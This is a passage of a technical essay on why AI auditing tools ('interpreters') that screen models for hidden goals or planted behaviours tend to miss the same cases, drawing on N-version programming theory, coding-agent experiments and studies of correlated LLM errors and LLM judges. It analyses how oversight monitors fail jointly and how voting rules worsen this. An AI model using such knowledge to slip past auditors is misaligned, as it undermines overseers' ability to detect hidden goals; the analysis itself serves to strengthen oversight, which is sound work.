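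If one interpreter misses a target, the target has a 90% chance of being hard, and the chance that the next interpreter also misses it rises from 10% to 41%. Three interpreters all miss the same 1.8% of targets, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. Five all miss the same 0.37%, about 370 times the independent rate of one in 100,000. Almost all the targets still missed are hard, and any one interpreter finds the problem in 55% of hard targets, so each additional interpreter removes a little over half of the remaining misses. An independent interpreter would remove 90%.

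### Any alarm, majority or unanimity

So far, a warning from any one interpreter has been enough to raise the alarm. Developers could instead require a majority, or require all the interpreters to agree. On a target with difficulty θ, three interpreters miss the problem with probability

- θ³ if any one of them can raise the alarm,
- 3θ² − 2θ³ if a majority must,
- 1 − (1 − θ)³ if all three must.

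The table averages these probabilities over the easy and hard targets. Its false-alarm figures are based on the assumption that sound models follow the same pattern, with 80% rarely looking suspicious and the other 20% triggering a false alarm 45% of the time.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, easy and hard targets | False alarms, independent | False alarms, easy and hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
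| One interpreter | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 1.8% | 27.1% | 19.6% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| All three | 27.1% | 19.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Varying difficulty hurts majority voting most. With independent errors, a majority of three cuts both misses and false alarms by more than two thirds, but here it cuts them only from 10% to 8.5%, while requiring three interpreters instead of one. It nearly eliminates the already rare misses on easy targets but reduces misses on hard targets only from 45% to 42.5%. If misses are the main worry, two interpreters that can each raise the alarm do better than a majority of three, missing only 4.1% of targets, but they raise more false alarms. This is acceptable in a reactor protection system, where an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but safe, and designers often let either of two programs order one. For interpreters,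 whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on whether an alarm leads to a closer look or blocks a release.

Bishop's review gives another reason not to rely on a vote to find faults. When testers examined every disagreement among the three reactor programs, they found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. The experiments used different programs, and Bishop thinks the difference in procedure accounts for only part of the gap. Still, if two programs are wrong in the same way and the third is right, the two outvote the correct one, while investigating the disagreement can expose the mistake.

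On the hardest targets, voting does worse than a single interpreter. The majority's miss probability minus that of one interpreter is

(3θ² − 2θ³) − θ = θ(1 − θ)(2θ − 1),

which is negative if θ is below one half and positive if it is above. If each interpreter has a 60% chance of missing a target, a majority of three has a 65% chance and a majority of five a 68% chance. The average miss rate on AuditBench's hardest group of targets was about 78%. If a population of interpreters missed a target that often, a majority of three would miss it 87% of the time, while the rule that any interpreter can raise the alarm would bring misses down to 47%.

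A majority vote can miss more targets than a single interpreter even when the average miss rate is low. Suppose that one target in six is hard, that each interpreter misses a hard target with probability 0.6, and that none misses the others. The average miss rate is 10%, but a majority of three misses 10.8%. As the panel grows, its miss rate approaches 16.7%, because a large panel almost always misses the hard targets. Eckhardt and Lee found cases where an intermediate size was best, including one where the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose with more. They also proved that a majority beats a single system on average if θ never exceeds one half on inputs that can occur.

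That condition is plausible for very reliable software. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that each fail on about two inputs in 10,000, with no input causing more than 10% of them to fail. They calculated that a majority vote of five programs would fail about 100 times less often than one program. If failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

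### Systems built by different methods

In this model all the systems come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each development method have its own. Programs written by method A then have one difficulty function, θA, and programs written by method B have another, θB. A program from each, written separately, both fail on input x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaged over all inputs, this gives

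P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are unusually hard for one method tend to be unusually hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be unusually easy for the other. If the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals the variance of that function and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Forced diversity is meant to make the covariance small, or even negative.

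Suppose that methods A and B each find 20% of targets hard and 80% easy, with the same miss rates as before, but that no target is hard for both. Each method still misses 10% of targets. Both miss the same target 0.23% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent and 4.1% for two interpreters built by the same method. If half of A's hard targets are also hard for B, the joint rate is 2.1%. In this example, the methods fail independently only if 20% of A's hard targets are hard for B, the same proportion as among all targets.

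AuditBench gives a rough idea of how this might look in practice. The chat-only agent failed in 47 of 64 runs on deference to mistaken users and 4 of 64 on concern for animal welfare. The agent with summaries of another tool's conversations failed in 23 and 27. If runs on the same behaviour are independent, two chat-only runs would both miss 27.2% of the time on average, and one run of each kind would both miss 14.5%. The product of the two agents' average failure rates is 15.6%, so the covariance is slightly negative. These two behaviours are a favourable choice because each agent does better on one of them.

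Engineers have found little evidence of negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case "rather a contrived one" and see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation in a real system. Bishop, however, reports strongly negative correlations between some pairs of faults in the reactor programs. When one program was wrong it could only output 1, and when the other was wrong it could only output 0, so the two could never be wrong at the same time.

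Even with a positive covariance, mixing methods has an advantage. The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for two systems built by A and two built by B, because

E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB] = E[(θA − θB)²],

and a square cannot be negative. So if pairs from A and pairs from B are equally good, a mixed pair is at least as good as either. Littlewood and Miller extend this to larger panels where any one system is enough. With five systems and three equally good methods, it is better to divide them two, two and one than three, one and one.

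If the methods differ in quality, the choice is harder. Suppose that method A is as in the example and that method B misses half of all targets, independently of A. A pair with one interpreter from each method misses 5% of targets, more than the 4.1% for two interpreters from A. Now suppose that method C misses 10% of the targets that are hard for A and 35% of the others. It misses 30% overall, three times as many as A, but a pair from A and C misses only 1.25%. A weak method can therefore be a good partner if it does well on the targets that are hard for the other method, but independence alone does not make up for poor quality.

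Under majority voting, a panel of interpreters built by different methods can miss more targets than a panel built by one method. Suppose that methods A, B and C each always miss two groups of targets, and that each group is 5% of the total. A and B both miss the first group, B and C the second, and A and C the third. A majority vote then misses all three groups, or 15% of targets, whereas three interpreters built by method A would miss only 10%. If one interpreter is enough to flag a target, the mixed panel misses nothing. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on how the panel combines its reports.

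The model also applies to methods of finding faults, and interpreters are more like these methods than like control programs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) found in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining such methods depends on how effective each one is and on how their misses depend on one another.

### Are interpreters random draws from a population?

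The mathematics of these models is not in dispute, but how well they describe real interpreters depends mostly on whether each system is a separate random draw. Eckhardt and Lee conceded that even experiments would rarely meet this condition strictly. Students working alone come fairly close, but AI developers work in a small field and can share training text, published methods, tools and even the underlying language model. If two interpreters share such things, their failures may be correlated even on a given target, so their joint failure rate can be higher than E[θ²].

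Suppose every interpreter uses the same tool, and the tool hides the problem in 45% of the hard targets. All the interpreters miss the problem in those targets and find it in the other hard ones. The average miss rate is still 10%, but two interpreters now both miss the problem in 9.0% of targets instead of 4.1%, and adding more interpreters does not reduce this. Littlewood and colleagues describe the Eckhardt and Lee model as the most pessimistic case, because real teams always differ in ways that affect their mistakes. That is a fair description if the teams work separately, but the model can be too optimistic if their mistakes share a common cause.

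It is also unclear which population of interpreters to use. A target's difficulty, θ, depends on how the systems in the population were built, so a target that most current interpreters miss might be easy for interpreters built another way. In the shared-tool example, each hard target has θ = 0.45 in the full population, but a θ of either 0 or 1 if we restrict the population to interpreters that use the tool.

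The models also describe averages, while a developer or regulator relies on a particular pair of interpreters. That pair's joint failure rate is the product of the two individual rates plus the covariance of their failures, and it can be much lower or higher than the population average. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs that never fail on the same input could still come from a population with constant difficulty, just as a fair coin can land heads twice.

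Estimating θ(x) directly would require running many separately built systems on the same input, which is rarely possible outside an experiment. Developers can easily run one interpreter many times on a target, but this measures only how often that interpreter misses it. If interpreters differ in how well they handle a target, two runs of the same interpreter will on average miss it together more often than two interpreters drawn separately, so repeated runs cannot replace a panel.

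Littlewood and colleagues suggest a less demanding calculation. They divide the inputs into classes, measure each system's failure rate in each class, multiply the rates within each class, and average the products. The true joint failure rate is probably higher than this average, because difficulty usually still varies within a class. They therefore treat the average as a limit on how reliable anyone may claim a pair of systems to be. The 14.5% calculated from AuditBench is such an average.

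Finally, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs keep coming from the same distribution, but screening models with interpreters changes it. In the example, if developers release only models that one interpreter has passed, 90% of the released models with a problem will be hard ones. A second interpreter that misses 10% of problems before the screening would miss 41% of those that remain.

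## Does the result hold when AI systems write the programs?

Knight and Leveson relied on students at two universities to write their 27 programs. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, make it practical to repeat the experiment with more versions and to vary how the agents write them. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggested that several language models might share weaknesses, as programmers with similar training do. Jones (2026), in the same discussion, expected different models and programming languages to reduce the overlap, and pointed out that it is easier to combine Chinese and American models than to hire programmers from different cultures. Two studies from the summer of 2026 partly support both views.

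### Forty-eight programs for the same interceptor

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus kept as much of the 1986 design as they could. They ran 23 language models inside five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each combination for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal, 69 in all. Every agent received the original specification, fifteen sample inputs with the right answers, and the function for comparing numbers with limited precision. The instructions suggested no algorithm.

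The acceptance test was again 200 random inputs, and 48 programs passed. Of the other 21 agents, 12 produced no usable program, five wrote programs that crashed immediately, and four wrote programs that gave a wrong answer. The agents had only one attempt, as Derek Jones points out on his blog, Shape of Code, whereas the students could debug their programs until they passed.

The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. The experimenters compared the answers with a reference program of their own, which they had checked with 82 tests. They defined a failure as Knight and Leveson had. In this run, 27 programs never failed, two failed between 10 and 99 times, eighteen failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and one failed 10,469 times. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 programs failed at least once, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.)

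Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test again rejects independence (z = 29.2). The gap looks even larger among programs in the same language. In each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 24 expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal, and z is between 81 and 253.

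The test counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. Adding more programs that fail on the same 419 inputs raises the expected number of coincident failures but leaves the observed number unchanged, so z falls even though more programs are failing together. The test therefore can't establish that mixing languages removed most of the dependence. To see how far failures overlap, we need to compare the programs in pairs.

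### Pairs that fail on exactly the same inputs

Ron and colleagues did this with the φ (phi) correlation. For programs A and B with failure rates pA and pB,

φ = (P(both fail) − pA pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB)).

φ is 1 if the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, about 0 if their failures overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less. For two programs that fail equally often, φ equals the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for joint misses. φ is undefined if either program never fails, which leaves 210 pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once.

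Of the 52 pairs from the same agent tool, 34 (65%) had φ = 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The share fell only to 55% (87 of 158) for pairs from different tools. The share with a φ of zero or less rose from 12% to 32%. Changing the language did no better, since 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages (55%) had φ = 1. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the model, because each tool ran its own set of models. Different tools could also run models from the same developer, since OpenCode ran some of Google's Gemma models and the Gemini tool ran Google's Gemini models.

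φ can also be low when one program's failures lie entirely inside another's. If one program fails on 419 inputs and a second fails on the same 419 and on 10,050 others, φ is only 0.2, although the second program is no help on any input where the first fails.

The published counts allow a more exact reconstruction. There were 121 pairs with φ = 1, and sixteen programs that all fail on the same inputs make 120 pairs. The counts for each language fit if sixteen programs (eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal) failed on the same 419 inputs and no others. Two more programs, including the worst one, failed on these 419 and on others. One further pair failed together on ten other inputs, which brings the total to 429. On this reading, nine of the seventeen Rust programs made no errors on the million inputs, and the other eight failed on the same 419.

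### Circumcircles

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Three of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the agents' programs went wrong mostly on the two that use points spaced apart in the sequence. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points. If the triangle they form has an angle of more than 90 degrees, the diameter of this circle is the triangle's longest side. Many of the agents' programs computed the circumcircle instead, which passes through all three points and can be far larger.

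A circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three, their circumcircle, has a radius of 13. If the condition specifies a radius of 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't. As three points get closer to lying on a line, the circumcircle grows without limit. Some of the students in 1986 also mishandled points in a line, but they made a different mistake.

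A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests about 92% of the time, so the acceptance test had little chance of catching this fault.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits two other conditions that compare an angle with 180 degrees. A program can measure the angle on either side, as 170 degrees or as 190, and the choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the comparison function treats two numbers as equal if they differ by a small enough fraction of their size, so the choice can change the result in borderline cases. Some programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the opposite side from the reference program and were marked wrong. The explanation doesn't fit the circumcircle mistake as well, because whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question, and a better specification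 would help only by spelling out the method. Knight and Leveson had said much the same of their students' shared faults.

### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its members failed. The average fell from 387 failures per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

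Almost all of the 131 comes from the circumcircle inputs. Eighteen of the 48 programs fail on each of those 419 inputs. The number of groups with at least two of the eighteen is

(153 × 30) + 816 = 5,406,

since there are 153 ways to choose two of the eighteen, 30 other programs to complete the group, and 816 ways to choose all three from the eighteen. Each of these groups fails 419 times. Spread over 17,296 groups, that is 130.96 failures per group, and the published average is 130.99. The 46 groups that include both members of the pair with ten shared failures supply the difference.

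In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each of these inputs has a difficulty of about 0.375 (18 out of 48), and a majority of three still gets it wrong 31% of the time. The same calculation gives about 111 failures for an average group of five.

Voting did remove the failures that only one program made. But most of these came from a single program, the one that failed 10,469 times, and there are easier ways to get rid of it. It had about a 12% chance of passing the acceptance test, and another 2,000 random tests would almost certainly have exposed it. A circumcircle program would still pass those 2,000 tests about 43% of the time. Without the worst program, the average program fails 173 times in a million and the average group of three fails 123 times, so the improvement from voting shrinks from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.4. The same calculation from Knight and Leveson's tables gives an improvement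 of about a factor of 19 for the students' programs.

A user who investigated disagreements instead of taking the majority answer would do much better. In 4,590 of the 5,406 groups that fail on the circumcircle inputs, the third program is right but outvoted. The other 816 groups, 4.7% of all groups, consist entirely of circumcircle programs, so they produce no disagreement to investigate.

Some of the outvoted programs came from Codex. Its eleven admitted programs, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5 series of models, never failed. Using Codex alone would have given a perfect record on this problem, and adding other agents could not have improved on it. But nobody could have known this from the acceptance test, and eleven programs for one small problem don't show that Codex would do as well on another.

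### Twelve models on 224 problems

Ron and colleagues had one problem and one program for each combination, so they couldn't tell how much of the overlap was due to that particular geometry problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. With five attempts at each combination, this comes to about 200,000 programs.

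They started from 1,651 problems and dropped those that were too easy, too hard or too short, along with six that had more than one valid answer. Each remaining problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 edge-case tests, with inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. The correct outputs came from human-written solutions. As with an acceptance test, a program had to pass three basic tests to be counted, and 41% failed.

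For each pair of programs, they asked whether the two failed on more of the same tests than chance would predict. If programs A and B fail FA and FB of T tests, and their failures fall at random, they should share E = FA FB / T failures on average. The Z score measures how far the actual number of shared failures, O, departs from this:

Z = (O − E) / √(FA FB (T − FA)(T − FB) / (T²(T − 1))).

If two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Z is 3 if they fail the same three tests and −1.3 if they share no failures. Z accounts for how many tests each program fails, so two poor programs don't get a high score just for failing often. Knight and Leveson's z describes a whole population of programs, while this Z describes a single pair.

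The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, where 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts. On edge cases, the average was 3.39 and the share was 72%. Pato Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more aligned on difficult inputs. This is probably right, but the increase in Z overstates the change. Z equals φ multiplied by √(T − 1), so the same correlation produces a larger Z when there are more tests. The averages correspond to a φ of roughly 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases. Even that rise would disappear if the three basic tests were taken from the ten ordinary ones, since T would then be 7 and φ about 0.83.

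The Z score also assumes that every test is equally hard, which the paper lists as a limitation. A positive Z may mean that two models reason alike, or only that some tests are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee argue that varying difficulty is enough to produce shared failures. Either way, shared failures make a vote less reliable than it would be if the models failed independently.

The choice of model mattered most. Z was 0.36 higher for two programs by the same model than for two by different models, and on edge cases the gap was 0.78. Programming language mattered less, and prompting hardly mattered, with a gap of 0.03. Even asking for an unconventional solution did not make the failures noticeably different. Failures overlapped much less for some pairs of models than for others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a Z of 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku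 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, had a Z of 2.40.

### How much of the possible gain voting delivered

To measure how much this overlap reduces the benefit of voting, Pato Nogueira and colleagues defined *redundancy effectiveness* as the actual gain from voting divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The gain is how much more often the group is correct than its average member. They count a program or voting group as correct on a problem only if it passes every test. To calculate how often the group would be correct in the independent case, they use each program's failure rate to find the probability that a majority passes one test, then multiply that probability across all the tests.

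For example, suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests, so none is fully correct. If their failures were independent, the majority would pass any given test 97.2% of the time, and all ten tests about 75% of the time. If the majority actually passed all ten tests in only a third of such groups, redundancy effectiveness would be about 0.44.

That is roughly what happened. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five, and effectiveness was 0.43 and 0.44. (The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper, since only 68% of the admitted programs passed every test. The voting analysis may leave out the edge cases.)

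| Programs in the group | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In groups of three programs, each of the twelve models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with further attempts of its own. But in groups of five, single-model groups were more reliable in absolute terms than mixed groups, at 0.94 compared with 0.91. The paper attributes this to the basic tests, which removed many programs by weak models and left strong models overrepresented in the single-model groups.

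No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best mixed pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. For one pair of weak models, groups of five did worse than their average member. The same can happen outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

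Pato Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems to find out why they failed. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same flaw, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. The task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and the programs relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of the layout. Brilliant and colleagues had found the opposite in the students' programs, where apparently different mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. Programs with the same flaw may rarely fail together on one set of tests, but other inputs could make them all fail at once.

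The study left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and its problems date from 2021, so some models may have seen them in training. Pato Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are self-contained and precise, and that diversity missing here is unlikely to appear in larger systems. Knight and Leveson's critics argued instead that a small problem leaves programmers little room to differ. Neither claim has been tested directly with AI systems.

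### From programs to interpreters

An interpreter is usually also a language-model agent with tools, so these two studies are closer to its situation than the 1986 experiment. Varying the prompt probably has a weak effect here too, so giving one model several differently worded instructions to audit a target is unlikely to produce very different blind spots. Using different models should help more, though on this evidence it would give less than half of the benefit expected from independence.

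The circumcircle case also shows that a panel's usefulness depends on how it combines its members' answers. Suppose 37.5% of the available interpreters lack some piece of knowledge, and therefore miss every target whose problem depends on it. A majority vote of three would still miss about 31% of those targets. If a flag from any one interpreter were enough, the panel would miss only about 5%.

The numbers don't carry over to AI interpreters. The circumcircle programs failed 4 times in 10,000, far less often than the AuditBench interpreters, and neither study shows how many interpreters might share a given gap.

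The most important difference from interpreting AI models is that programs have a specification and an oracle, a reliable source of right answers. Ron and colleagues could check 48 million program runs automatically because a reference program gave the correct output for every input. Nobody has such a reference for whether a newly trained model has a hidden goal. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour, interpretability tools are most needed where no other method can check the answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but does not mention it.

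The best available substitute is a set of similar questions with known answers. Some of these questions are about planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* instead uses questions about why a model behaved oddly, which researchers can answer by changing the prompt and running the model again. Failure on such questions is a bad sign for the harder cases, but success is weaker evidence because the causes researchers can check may not resemble the ones interpreters have to find.

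Disagreement is also harder to use with AI interpreters than with programs. If two programs give different outputs for one input, at least one is wrong, and the specification can settle which. *DECODE* (2026) examines automated explanations of features, the separate patterns into which one technique breaks down a network's activations, and reports that different explainers often give contradictory explanations of the same feature. Without a known right answer, a contradiction shows that at least one explanation is wrong but not which. Reports can also differ without contradicting each other. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* notes that equally valid explanations may differ in framing or level of detail, so before interpreters can vote, someone has to decide which of their reports mean the same thing. In that study, a language model, GPT-5, matched the agent's explanations to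 those of human researchers.

Even the human answers can be wrong. Researchers had labelled one attention head, a component that determines which earlier words a model draws on, as attending to the previous word. *Pitfalls* reports that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. An experiment that used the published label as its oracle would mark an interpreter wrong for rejecting it. If two interpreters rejected it for good reason, the experiment would wrongly record a coincident failure.

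## Do language models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties. They have an answer key, it is clear whether two answers match, and public leaderboards store the answers that hundreds of language models gave to the same questions. Researchers have used these records to check the common assumption that models from different companies have different weaknesses because different teams trained them separately. The two coding studies could not settle this because neither isolated the effect of the developer from that of the model.

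### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The data came from two leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models, including proprietary ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 14,042 questions with four options.

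When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm, on average. Picking at random among the wrong options would have produced a match 12.7% and 33.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than random choice would predict.

Some of the closest pairs are related models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them based on the other, matched 97% of the time. But Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Anyone choosing a panel by company name would have counted them as two different models.

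The researchers then used regression to estimate how much a shared developer adds when accuracy and other features are held constant. On Helm, an average pair from different developers matched 60.2% of the time, and a shared developer added 2.2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the figures were 39.8% and 6.6 points, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. In a third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of 0.65 for an average pair from different companies. A shared company added 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

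Choosing models from different developers removes little of the overlap in their mistakes. On Helm, it removes about 7% of the overlap beyond what random matching would produce. On Hugging Face, changing both developer and architecture removes about a third of that excess, probably because many of the models there are adaptations of the same base models. These estimates are less precise than their small standard errors suggest, because the regression treats every pair of models as a separate observation even though each model appears in many pairs.

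On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the developer. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched 73.8% of the time. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raised the rate only from 39.8% to 44.8%.

### From matching answers to joint failures

The match rate does not measure how often two models are both wrong. For interpreters, that frequency matters more. Two interpreters that miss the same problem both return a clean report, so their wrong answers always match.

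The appendix to the study by Kim and colleagues contains enough to estimate the joint failure rate. It reports how often pairs agree on all questions and how often they agree when at least one model is wrong. Write u for the share of questions that at least one model gets wrong, and a for the rate of agreement on those questions. The two models then agree on

1 − u + au

of all questions. For an average Helm pair from different developers, overall agreement is 68.95% and a is 24.04%, so u is 40.9%. The two give the same wrong answer on 9.8% of all questions. Since they match in 60.2% of the cases where both are wrong, both must be wrong on about 16.3% of questions. Each model alone is wrong on about 28.6%.

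The table repeats the calculation for pairs whose accuracy is one standard deviation below or above average. The last column gives the correlation ρ from the earlier formula for joint misses. The figures are approximate because they combine the averages from three separate regressions.

| Accuracy of both models | Each wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
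| Below average | 40% | 25% | 16% | 0.36 |
| Average | 29% | 16% | 8% | 0.40 |
| Above average | 15% | 9% | 2% | 0.54 |

The errors of two average models from the same developer have a correlation of about 0.44. If two interpreters each missed 10% of problems, they would both miss the same 5.0% at that correlation, 4.6% at the 0.40 correlation for different developers, and 1% if their errors were independent. On Hugging Face, the correlation is about 0.45 for pairs that share neither developer nor architecture, and about 0.6 for pairs that share both.

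Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by twenty firms, each of which used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant needed a high ranking from only one model to get an interview. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any firm. With rankings from the 20 models in the study, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement between models may not all be error.

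### Tempting answers and hard questions

The random baseline treats all wrong options as equally tempting, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose that on every four-option question, one wrong option attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that have nothing else in common would then match 59% of the time, since

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.594.

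This is almost exactly the average on Helm, so we can't tell from the match rate alone whether the models share a weakness or the questions contain a convincing wrong answer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline on newer models. They put questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and asked each question five times. For each pair, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. They estimated how tempting the wrong answers were from the other 36 models. If the two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and two wrong answers from the other models coincide with probability h, the expected rate is

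h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

Even after an allowance for decoys, models shared more wrong answers than expected. The excess, as a share of the largest excess possible, was about 0.17 for the pairs whose ordinary writing was most alike and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike. Two models' writing counted as more alike the better a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's.

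This baseline can be too high or too low. If all 38 models learned the same falsehood in training, the other 36 will also choose it, so the calculation will attribute the shared error to a tempting option and the excess will be too small. The excess can also be too large, because the fraction in the formula assumes that a model is equally likely to be wrong on every question. Suppose that two models each get 60% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones wrong, that a fifth of the questions are hard, and that h is 0.6. Each model is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent on any given question, but the excess is still 0.09. Varying difficulty, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, could therefore account for much of the excess that Tieman and Markou found.

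Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. He measured correlations between questions, which removes the effect of each question's average difficulty. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letters instead of moving with the answers. It depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining structure was barely significant, and he traced it to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

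If this holds generally, models fail together mostly because the same questions are hard for all of them, and no large group of models shares weaknesses that the others lack. But a sample of 24 models may be too small to detect modest differences between developers, like those Kim and colleagues found. Either way, a second model would help less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

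### CAPA, and judges that share mistakes with the models they judge

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which combines shared errors with matching answers. CAPA uses the probability a language model assigns to each option instead of only its top choice. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions.

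The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If they give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and n is the number of options in a question, then

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1)).

CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The agreement measure κ is 0 if the models agree as often as independent ones would and 1 if they always agree. Suppose that two models answer four-option questions with certainty and are right 80% of the time. If they were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they instead get the same questions wrong, κ is 1 when they always choose the same wrong answer and 0.42 when they never do. An older measure, error consistency, would be 1 in both cases because it depends only on whether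 each model was right.

When there are only two possible answers, such as "clean" and "not clean", CAPA reduces to error consistency. If the two systems also miss equally often, CAPA equals the correlation ρ in the formula for joint misses, so someone who measured it on interpreters' verdicts could use it directly to estimate how often both miss. On questions with more options, CAPA and ρ differ, and CAPA shares the random baseline's weakness of assuming that an independent model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

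Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study how language models judge other models' answers. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and had 39 models answer each one both in free text and by choosing an option. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84.

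Much of the correlation between a model's similarity to its judge and the score it receives reflects ability, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version, at 51% compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen.

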